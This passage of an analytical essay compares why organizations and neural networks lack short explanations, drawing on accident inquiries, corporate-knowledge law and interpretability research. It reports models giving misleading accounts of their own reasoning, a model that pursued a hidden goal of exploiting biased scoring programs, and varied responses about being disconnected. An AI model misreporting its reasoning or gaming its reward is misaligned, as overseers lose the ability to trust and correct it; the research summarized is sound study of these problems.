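- The Black Hawks carried external fuel tanks, which made them look more like Hinds, as the Los Angeles Times' *Elaborate Safety Measures Failed to Avert Disaster* reported at the time.
- AWACS controllers who had earlier tracked the helicopters did not warn the pilots.

None of these failures was enough on its own. Helicopters had flown with the wrong code before and returned safely, and a warning can still stop a pilot who misidentifies an aircraft. Scott Snook, an Army officer who had been a victim of friendly fire, therefore wrote separate accounts of the individuals, the groups and the organizations, and a fourth that connected them.

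The connecting account relies on what Snook calls *practical drift*, the slow separation of daily practice from written procedure. Planners write rules for a whole operation, and each unit replaces the rules that don't suit its work with habits that do. This causes no trouble at first because the units seldom depend on one another, but each still assumes that the others follow the rules. When an unusual event brings them together, their habits conflict. In Iraq, the written orders required fighters to search the area before other aircraft entered it. Army helicopters had for some time been entering before the fighters, whose pilots still expected to find no other aircraft there.

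Some of the many mistakes may also share a cause. Air Force planners had never fully included the Army's helicopters in their system, which helps to explain the problems with the flight orders, the transponder codes and the radios. A shared cause makes the accident less surprising. If four safeguards each fail independently on one flight in ten, all four fail on one flight in 10,000. If three of them always fail together, on one flight in ten, and the fourth still fails independently, all four fail on one flight in a hundred. "The planners left the helicopters out" is a short explanation of several failures, and someone who had noticed it in 1993 could have searched for others. It doesn't explain what the pilots saw or why the controllers kept quiet, so a considerable part of the accident still had no short explanation after the investigation.

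Inspectors can look for practical drift before an accident by measuring the gap between rules and habits in units that rarely work together. After an accident, though, the idea is very easy to apply. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 jet over the Red Sea. Within days, Maritime Safety Innovation Lab's *Lessons from the Red Sea* (2024) had used Snook's framework to interpret the event as a case of "systemic fragility". At that point the public had almost no evidence of which practices, if any, had drifted, so the explanation's apparent fit did little to support it.

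### Where does Facebook keep a person's data?

In March 2022, two veteran Facebook engineers, Eugene Zarashow and Steven Elia, testified in a lawsuit over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained the data of millions of users. Daniel Garrie, a court-appointed expert, was trying to find out what information Facebook stored about a person and where. The engineers did not know, as The Intercept (2022) first reported. The hearing concerned 55 of the company's subsystems, and Vice quotes Zarashow as saying he would be surprised if even one person could say conclusively where in them personal data might be. The engineers also described a culture in which people wrote few design documents and often relied on the code as its own description.

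Meta, Facebook's parent company, replied that its systems were sophisticated and that it should not be surprising if no single engineer could answer every question about where each piece of data was. It also said it had invested heavily in controls over how it used data. This is a fair response to the claim that one person ought to know everything, but it doesn't answer Garrie's question, which the company could have answered with a document written by many people.

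Facebook lacked an inventory. AppleInsider quotes Zarashow as saying that several teams on the advertising side would have to track down where the data went, which implies that they could do it with enough work. At 200 words per subsystem, a description of all 55 would take 11,000 words, which a lawyer could read in about an hour. Describing how data moves between them would take longer, because 55 subsystems have 2,970 possible one-way connections. Nobody had written such a document in 2022, but the testimony gives no reason to think it couldn't be written.

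An inventory, like any other complete record, would not explain why the data was where it was. There could also be a short explanation without an inventory. For example, if every team could copy the data it needed without registering the copy, that rule would explain why the data had scattered and predict that it would keep scattering, even though nobody could use it to find a single file. So although the hearing is good evidence that knowledge in a large company is dispersed, it is poor evidence that the company's behavior has no short explanation.

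### Knowing how it ended

Investigators already know the outcome when they start work, and this affects what they see, an effect psychologists call *hindsight bias*. In a 1975 experiment, Baruch Fischhoff gave people a description of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and told some of them how it ended. Those people judged that ending more likely than the others did, even when he asked them to ignore what they knew.

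In hindsight, people tend to explain a disaster with a short story in which someone missed an obvious warning. Suppose engineers write memos about a hundred serious concerns, and only one comes true. After the disaster, investigators will find the memo that predicted it, and the manager who ignored it will look foolish. But a manager who stopped work for every such memo would have stopped it needlessly 99 times. To judge the manager fairly, investigators also need to see the 99 memos about problems that never happened.

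This objection applies less to the Challenger inquiry than to most, because the night before the launch the engineers predicted trouble with a specific part under specific conditions. Even so, nobody could have been certain that the seals would fail. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, pointed out to Boisjoly that a proof of failure would have been wrong, since five of the seals had held. At best, the engineers could have forecast a high risk, and they had no figures to express it.

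Vaughan expected interviews after such a public disaster to be "distorted by retrospection", as she told Davies, so she spent years studying documents from before the launch and only then questioned NASA's staff. She found that much of what looked suspicious afterwards was normal in aerospace engineering, where no test can reproduce all the forces of a flight. But she still chose to study the joint that failed, and she knew which memos had turned out to matter.

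A long account can therefore suffer from hindsight as much as a short one, and its detail may make it more convincing than it should be. Investigators counted 130 mistakes in the helicopter case, but they might have found 120 if they had looked as hard at an ordinary day in the same operation. If so, most of the list would describe how the operation always worked, and only the other ten mistakes would help explain why it went wrong on April 14. Comparing the accident with uneventful days is tedious, but investigators have to do it to know how long the explanation needs to be.

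### When it pays not to know

Hindsight makes investigators too ready to conclude that someone knew, while the organizations they investigate often have an incentive to say that no one did. A company that says it cannot find its records may avoid handing them over, and it may escape a charge that depends on knowledge if no one there knew the whole truth. In February 2023 the judge in the Facebook case ordered Meta and its lawyers to pay about $925,000 for obstructing the plaintiffs' requests for evidence. The order is a reason to check claims of ignorance, though it does not show that the engineers' testimony was false.

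American courts had faced this problem long before. In the First Circuit's *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a customer had withdrawn more than $10,000 in cash on 31 occasions, each time by handing a teller several checks, each for less than that amount. The law required the bank to report cash transactions above $10,000, but it had reported none of these. Under what is called the *collective knowledge doctrine*, the trial judge told the jury that the bank's knowledge was the sum of what its employees knew in their work. If one employee knew one part of the reporting rule and others knew the rest, the bank knew all of it.

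The bank objected that this would convict it merely for having a "poor communications network". The First Circuit upheld the conviction, reasoning that large companies divide knowledge among their employees and cannot claim innocence on the grounds that no one person had combined it. Like the political theorists who worry about the problem of many hands, the judges did not want responsibility to disappear as an organization grew.

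Yet the case is a poor example of an act that nobody understood. One teller testified that her head teller knew the withdrawals were reportable and once chose not to file because the man was "a good customer", which explains at least that occasion. The jury nevertheless acquitted the customer and two former head tellers and convicted only the bank. Later retellings have made the case fit the doctrine better than it did. Elliott writes in *The (Guilty) Brain of the Firm* that the customer used a different teller for each transaction, so that none of them saw the total, but according to the court's opinion he presented all the checks to one teller, who handed him the whole sum.

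Other courts have limited the doctrine. Science Applications International Corporation advised the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission on recycling slightly radioactive material while also working for companies with an interest in the subject. A jury found that it had knowingly made false claims for payment, and the trial court entered a judgment of about $6.5 million. The D.C. Circuit's *United States of America v. Science Applications International Corporation* (2010) set aside the false-claims verdict and ordered a new trial. The instructions had allowed the jury to find knowledge even if no individual knew about both the contract and the conflicting work, and even if the company had taken reasonable steps to look for conflicts. The court refused to let plaintiffs prove guilt by combining separate pieces of innocent knowledge. But it added that evidence that a company's structure had kept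 it from learning the truth could help show deliberate ignorance or reckless disregard, which the law also punishes.

*How DOJ Is Rethinking Corporate Crime Prosecution Tactics* (Nyquist, Bronstein and Woldemichael, 2026) distinguishes collective knowledge from collective intent. Suppose one employee certifies that a company has no conflict of interest, while another knows of a conflict but not of the certificate. If their knowledge is combined, the company knew the statement was false. It doesn't follow that the company meant to deceive anyone, and courts have generally refused to infer intent in this way. In the prosecution of the utility Pacific Gas and Electric over pipeline safety, a judge let an indictment stand although prosecutors had told the grand jury that it could consider the actions of all the employees together. At trial, however, the jury could find that the company had acted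 willfully only if a particular employee had.

Nyquist and colleagues also report that in 2025 Justice Department officials said prosecutors should focus on individual wrongdoing, not on knowledge scattered through a company. Nyquist and colleagues, who work for a law firm that defends corporations, welcome the change, but they warn companies not to seem to exploit divisions between departments, since prosecutors could treat that as deliberate.

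The doctrine can settle whether a company is liable without explaining what it did, because adding up what employees know shows what the company could have worked out but not why nobody did. Elliott proposes a test that comes closer to an explanation, which is whether the company's procedures could take in and act on the information that the law required. Suppose a tax preparer files a false return because the one employee who knew the truth was out sick. Elliott would not hold the company criminally liable if its normal procedures would have caught the error. He would if they could never have caught it, even if no one can reconstruct who knew what that day.

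## Do networks and organizations lack short explanations for the same reasons?

People who investigate organizations often lack information, because facts such as who knew what in a tax preparer's office on a particular day can be lost for good. This rarely happens with a neural network, since anyone who has the weights and the input can recompute every activation. The difficulty there is usually condensing all that information into a short explanation.

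### Lost facts and uncondensed facts

Suppose that 40 yes-or-no facts determined a committee's decision, and that its records and its members' memories preserve 25 of them. The other 15 allow 32,768 combinations, and investigators may have no way of telling which was the real one. The true explanation could still have been very short, such as a telephone call that the chair took at lunch and never mentioned. In that case, the evidence for it is gone and more work won't recover it, whereas more work on a network might always help explain its behavior.

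Repeating a network's run exactly takes some care. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that the same model can give different outputs for the same input, usually because it picks among likely fragments at random. With the random choice switched off, a run can be repeated exactly. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, repeated 1,264 questions to small open models this way and got the same choice every time. A model that browses the web or negotiates with customers is harder to rerun, because websites change and customers remember what happened the first time.

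Organizations can rerun some of their smaller decisions, though not one as large as a merger. In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein describe an insurance company that asked several underwriters to price the same cases. Its executives expected two underwriters to differ by about 10 percent, but the typical difference was 55 percent. A customer's premium therefore depended heavily on which underwriter happened to handle the case, and nobody could have learned this from that customer's file.

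### Words for the parts

People in an organization describe their work in words they share with outsiders. Budgets, job titles and minutes exist partly so that owners, auditors and courts can find out what the organization is doing. Networks have nothing similar, because ordinary training rewards a good prediction whether or not the features behind it match any human concept.

Explanations of an organization's behavior are also short because readers accept people as basic parts. "The treasurer opposed the loan because she feared running out of cash" is enough for most purposes, although nobody can explain how her brain produced the fear. An explanation that included her neurons might be longer than any network's. Some of the difference between the two cases therefore comes from where readers let the explanation stop.

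Researchers have made some progress in giving networks a vocabulary. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a copy of the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 to describe the original's features in words. An automated judge gave its descriptions of features it had not seen in training 76 points out of 100 for agreement with existing labels, compared with 40 for an untrained copy. But the features and labels came from a sparse dictionary, so the test left out whatever the dictionary missed.

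An official vocabulary can mislead people too. The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977) that organizations adopt many of their formal structures because outsiders expect them, and keep daily work only loosely connected to those structures. The organization chart may then be a short but inaccurate description of how the work is done. A network's features have no official titles, but a researcher's label for a feature can mislead in the same way.

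### How well models explain themselves

Organizations and language models can both explain themselves on request. In a study on the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59. Haiku replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens, but its attribution graph showed that it had combined the sum's last digit with a rough estimate of the sum. The researchers think Haiku learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add separately, through training that shaped its addition circuits directly, based on their results.

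Haiku's statements about what it knows are closer to its mechanism. When someone asks it a question, features for "can't answer" are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. When asked for a paper by the researcher Josh Batson, Haiku replied that it could not confidently name one. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a better-known AI researcher, it named one he did not write, apparently because his name was familiar enough to suppress the "can't answer" features. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, mention a similar finding that people can feel they have memorized something merely because it is familiar.

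These are single examples from an older model. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases, using a measure close to the definition of a short explanation. A model answered a question, for instance whether a patient with a certain profile had heart disease, and explained its answer. Other models then predicted its answer for a patient who differed in one or two respects, with and without reading the explanation. The score is

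(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If the predictions are right 70 percent of the time without the explanation and 79 percent with it, the score is 0.09 / 0.30, or 30 percent, meaning the explanation removed 30 percent of the mistakes. Actual scores ranged from 11 to 37 percent. Explanations written by a different model that had given the same answer helped less, even when that model was stronger.

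But between 5 and 15 percent of the explanations led all the predicting models to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 could let a car continue and kill four men, or make it swerve and kill four women. It let the car continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the sexes, it made the car swerve and kill the men. "It spared the women" predicts both choices and is shorter than the explanation GPT-5.2 gave. Most failures were less suspicious than this one. In questions about income, for example, misleading explanations were more common when a person's education or occupation changed, but not when their sex or race did. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models mainly have trouble putting complicated judgments into words.

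A self-explanation can improve predictions even if it doesn't come from inspecting internal states, much as a person can describe their views on heart disease without examining their brain. Singh and colleagues argue that tests of introspection have often failed to rule this out. In one test, models predicted labels that researchers computed from the models' activations, but simple classifiers given only the input did just as well.

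Another test inserts a concept into a model's activations and checks whether the model notices. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models can answer accurately, but not consistently. Singh and colleagues added trials in which only the wording of the prompt pushed the model toward the concept. Four open models often reported an insertion even in these trials, so they may only have been detecting that something was unusual.

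Training can improve a model's self-reports, but it can also teach the model to use the wrong evidence. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (Tang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that ordinary training led models to rely on signals that were only correlated with the state they were reporting. Models reported more accurately after training on values the researchers had deliberately altered.

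Li and colleagues found that the trained copy of Llama described the original's activations better than trained copies of other models did. On whole activations, without a dictionary, it scored 50. A Llama model almost nine times as large scored 13, then 34 after the researchers taught it to translate the smaller model's activations. Much of the copy's advantage therefore seems to come from sharing the original's internal code. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a review, calls the overall evidence for privileged self-knowledge mixed.

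### What people and organizations say afterwards

Psychologists found the same difficulty in people. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings. Forty percent chose the pair on the far right and 12 percent the pair on the far left. None of them mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied its influence when asked directly. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their choices using common theories about what causes such choices, which is why an observer would guess the same reasons.

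Haiku's account of carrying the 1 fits this description, since anyone could have guessed it. The models that Mayne and colleagues tested gave explanations that were more useful than an outsider's. The comparison is not quite fair to people, though, because the cause in the stocking experiment was odd and hidden, while the heart disease questions included every relevant fact.

Organizations also have reasons to prefer some explanations to others. James Bettman and Barton Weitz (1983) studied companies' letters to shareholders and found that managers cited outside causes more for bad results than for good ones. But Gerald Salancik and James Meindl (1984) found that managers of companies with erratic results were more willing to claim responsibility for both good and bad outcomes, and interpreted this as an attempt to appear in control. If they are right, some of the most confident explanations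 came from managers who had the least influence over events.

A model may write what a user wants to hear, much as a company may write what its shareholders want to hear. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) also finds that changing how a situation is described to a model can change the model's account of its own state, even when that state remains functionally the same. Investigators can compare a company's statements with emails written before anyone knew the outcome, and researchers can compare a model's statements with its activations if they know how to interpret them.

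### When a demand for reasons creates one

Asking for a reason can produce one that would not otherwise have been given. Rastogi asked small open models to choose among several candidates described in short profiles. In a pilot, the models explained what a rejected candidate lacked in 21 percent of cases without being asked, and in 73 percent when asked. Accuracy was about 68 percent either way. About a third of the specific complaints were false, because the profile contained the supposedly missing fact.

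Rastogi then supplied the missing fact and asked again. In one case, a model had rejected the film *The Hole in the Wall* because its profile did not mention the director's death. When he added a sentence about the death, the model chose that film. Adding an irrelevant sentence about a season of Chilean football did not change the model's choice. Across the first three models, supplying the named fact changed choices more often than adding an irrelevant sentence did, but there was no reliable difference in a second set of three models.

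His strongest result was that even an irrelevant sentence affected the choice more when he added it to the rejected rival's profile than to that of a candidate the model had never mentioned. The models may therefore have been more reliable at naming a rival that was nearly chosen than at explaining why it lost. He is an independent researcher who worked alone with small models, so larger ones may differ. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) finds that larger models are better at rewriting an input so that their own answer changes, which requires them to know what the answer depends on. But Mayne and colleagues saw no clear effect of size among commercial models.

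Institutions often limit the length of an explanation before anyone knows how many causes there were. American lenders must give a refused applicant the principal reasons, and the official commentary on the rule says listing more than four is unlikely to help. Suppose the contributions to a refusal shrink as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. The top four make up 58 percent of the total if there are 20 contributions, but only 21 percent if there are 10,000. The applicant gets the same short letter either way and can't tell how much it leaves out.

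A stated reason can also become a real cause. If a hiring panel has to give a written reason for rejecting someone and writes "too little experience", it may feel obliged to apply the same standard to the next candidate. The phrase may then explain later rejections well, even if it explains the first one poorly. Courts rely on this effect when they treat their earlier reasoning as binding. A reason that a language model writes before its answer can influence that answer, but it has no effect on a separate conversation unless someone copies it there.

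A reason is more likely to reveal an existing cause if it was recorded before anyone asked for it, or if it correctly predicts what happens when the case is changed. Engineers warned against launching Challenger in the cold before the disaster, so their reason meets the first condition. Nobody can rerun that launch in warmer weather, but a lender can check a reason such as low income in minutes by rerunning the same application with a higher income.

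### Goals as short explanations

"It was pursuing X" can be a short explanation even when nobody understands the mechanism. For example, people can predict that AlphaZero will win without predicting its moves. Knowing a system's goal should also let us predict what it will do when it can't use its usual method. If a city bans advertising posters, a firm that wants more customers will try something else, while a firm that puts up posters out of habit will stop.

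Even deliberate decisions seldom follow from one goal. Herbert Simon argued in *On the Concept of Organizational Goal* (1964) that decision-makers look for an action that satisfies a set of constraints, such as cost, safety and delivery dates. He thought it made more sense to call the entire set the goal than to single out one constraint. An explanation such as "the company wanted to save money" may therefore be true but leave out most of what determined the decision.

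In a blog post, the AI researcher Sohl-Dickstein (2023) proposed that more intelligent systems tend to pursue less consistent goals. He recruited 14 scientists he knew. Four listed a total of 60 organisms, people, organizations and machine learning models. Five ranked the list by intelligence, and six ranked it by coherence, which the instructions partly defined as how well a single fixed goal explains a thing's behavior. Within each category, entries ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

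The survey was tiny, and the raters disagreed widely about coherence. Sohl-Dickstein suggests that people may fail to recognize the goals of intelligent things. A crow, for example, might be as coherent as a sea anemone but do more that people don't understand. The instructions also mixed different ideas. A commenter discussing the work on the forum LessWrong argues that Google may seem less coherent than a thermostat just because it pursues many complicated goals, which is different from having parts that work against each other. The results are therefore better evidence of which behavior people find easy to summarize than of which behavior has a short explanation.

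Sohl-Dickstein later helped to measure something more precise. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave models the same task at least 30 times and split their errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

A model's error consists of bias, which repeats from run to run, and variance, which changes. *Error-incoherence* is the share of the total error that comes from variance. Models from 2025, including Sonnet 4 and o4-mini, became more incoherent as they reasoned for longer or took more actions. Even on a single question, the longer half of the attempts was more incoherent than the shorter half, though about equally accurate. On a question about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 responded differently in nearly every attempt, so "it wants to stay switched on" would have been a poor explanation of its responses.

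The effect of model size was less clear. Larger models in the Qwen3 family were less incoherent on easy questions. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though the results were noisy. Averaging several answers to the same question reduced the variance, as statistical theory predicts.

High error-incoherence doesn't mean that a goal explains a model's behavior badly. Suppose a model's error falls from 0.20 to 0.04 while the part due to variance falls from 0.05 to 0.03. Its incoherence has risen from 25 to 75 percent, but "it tries to give the right answer" now predicts its behavior better than before. Low incoherence doesn't establish that a model has a goal either. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that a broken model counts as extremely coherent if it always gives the same answer. A "Hot Mess" co-author conceded in the comments that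 "coherence" was a confusing name and suggested the more exact "cross-sample error-consistency".

The experiments still help show when a goal is worth looking for. If a model makes the same mistake in every run, a hidden goal might explain it, as one model's goal of exploiting biased scoring programs explained its habit of adding chocolate to recipes. If the mistakes change from run to run, a short explanation can at best predict how often they occur. Investigators of a company can rarely tell a stable purpose from a single accident, because they cannot ask a board of directors to make the same decision 30 times.

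### What the two cases have in common

Networks and organizations share some causes of long explanations, and these causes do not depend on what the parts are made of. The two resemble each other most in how they develop. Training changes weights in ways that improve predictions, and managers keep practices that seem to work. Neither process requires anyone to summarize the result. Networks and organizations also absorb arbitrary details from their surroundings, such as which sport an athlete plays or which customer always pays late. Both can contain redundant parts, such as layers in a model or votes on a council.

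Organizations would resemble networks more closely if they kept better records. Suppose a firm of 1,000 people recorded everything its staff saw, said and thought for a year. If each person made 20 small decisions on each of 250 working days, the record would contain five million decisions. Investigators would no longer lack information, but they would have to condense it, as researchers do with a network. Facebook's engineers were already partly in this position, because the code determined where personal data went and nobody had summarized it.

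### Where the comparison fails

The reasons mostly differ in the cases people have investigated. Investigators of the helicopter shootdown over Iraq lacked a record of what the pilots had seen, whereas the Alignment Research Center had all 432 weights of its network and still could not fully explain it.

An organization is also already divided into departments, and an investigator can often summarize one before studying the next. A transformer's layers are less separate because early layers can directly influence much later ones, so researchers have to find useful divisions themselves.

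An organization may make each of its most important decisions only once, so a historian's account of one can be correct even if no one can check its predictions.

People can also change their behavior after reading an explanation of it, whereas publishing a paper about a network doesn't change its weights. If an audit finds that managers turn away small clients to avoid paperwork, some managers will start accepting them before the next audit.

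Treating employees like neurons is misleading because an employee can notice a danger and object to it. Comparing a model to a company is also misleading, because it suggests that some part of the model knows the real reason and could report it. When Haiku described how it added, there may have been no such part. A company that wants to be able to explain its decisions has to record its reasons when it makes them, before it knows which decisions will matter. A network's developer can wait until something goes wrong to investigate, as long as it has kept the weights and the input.
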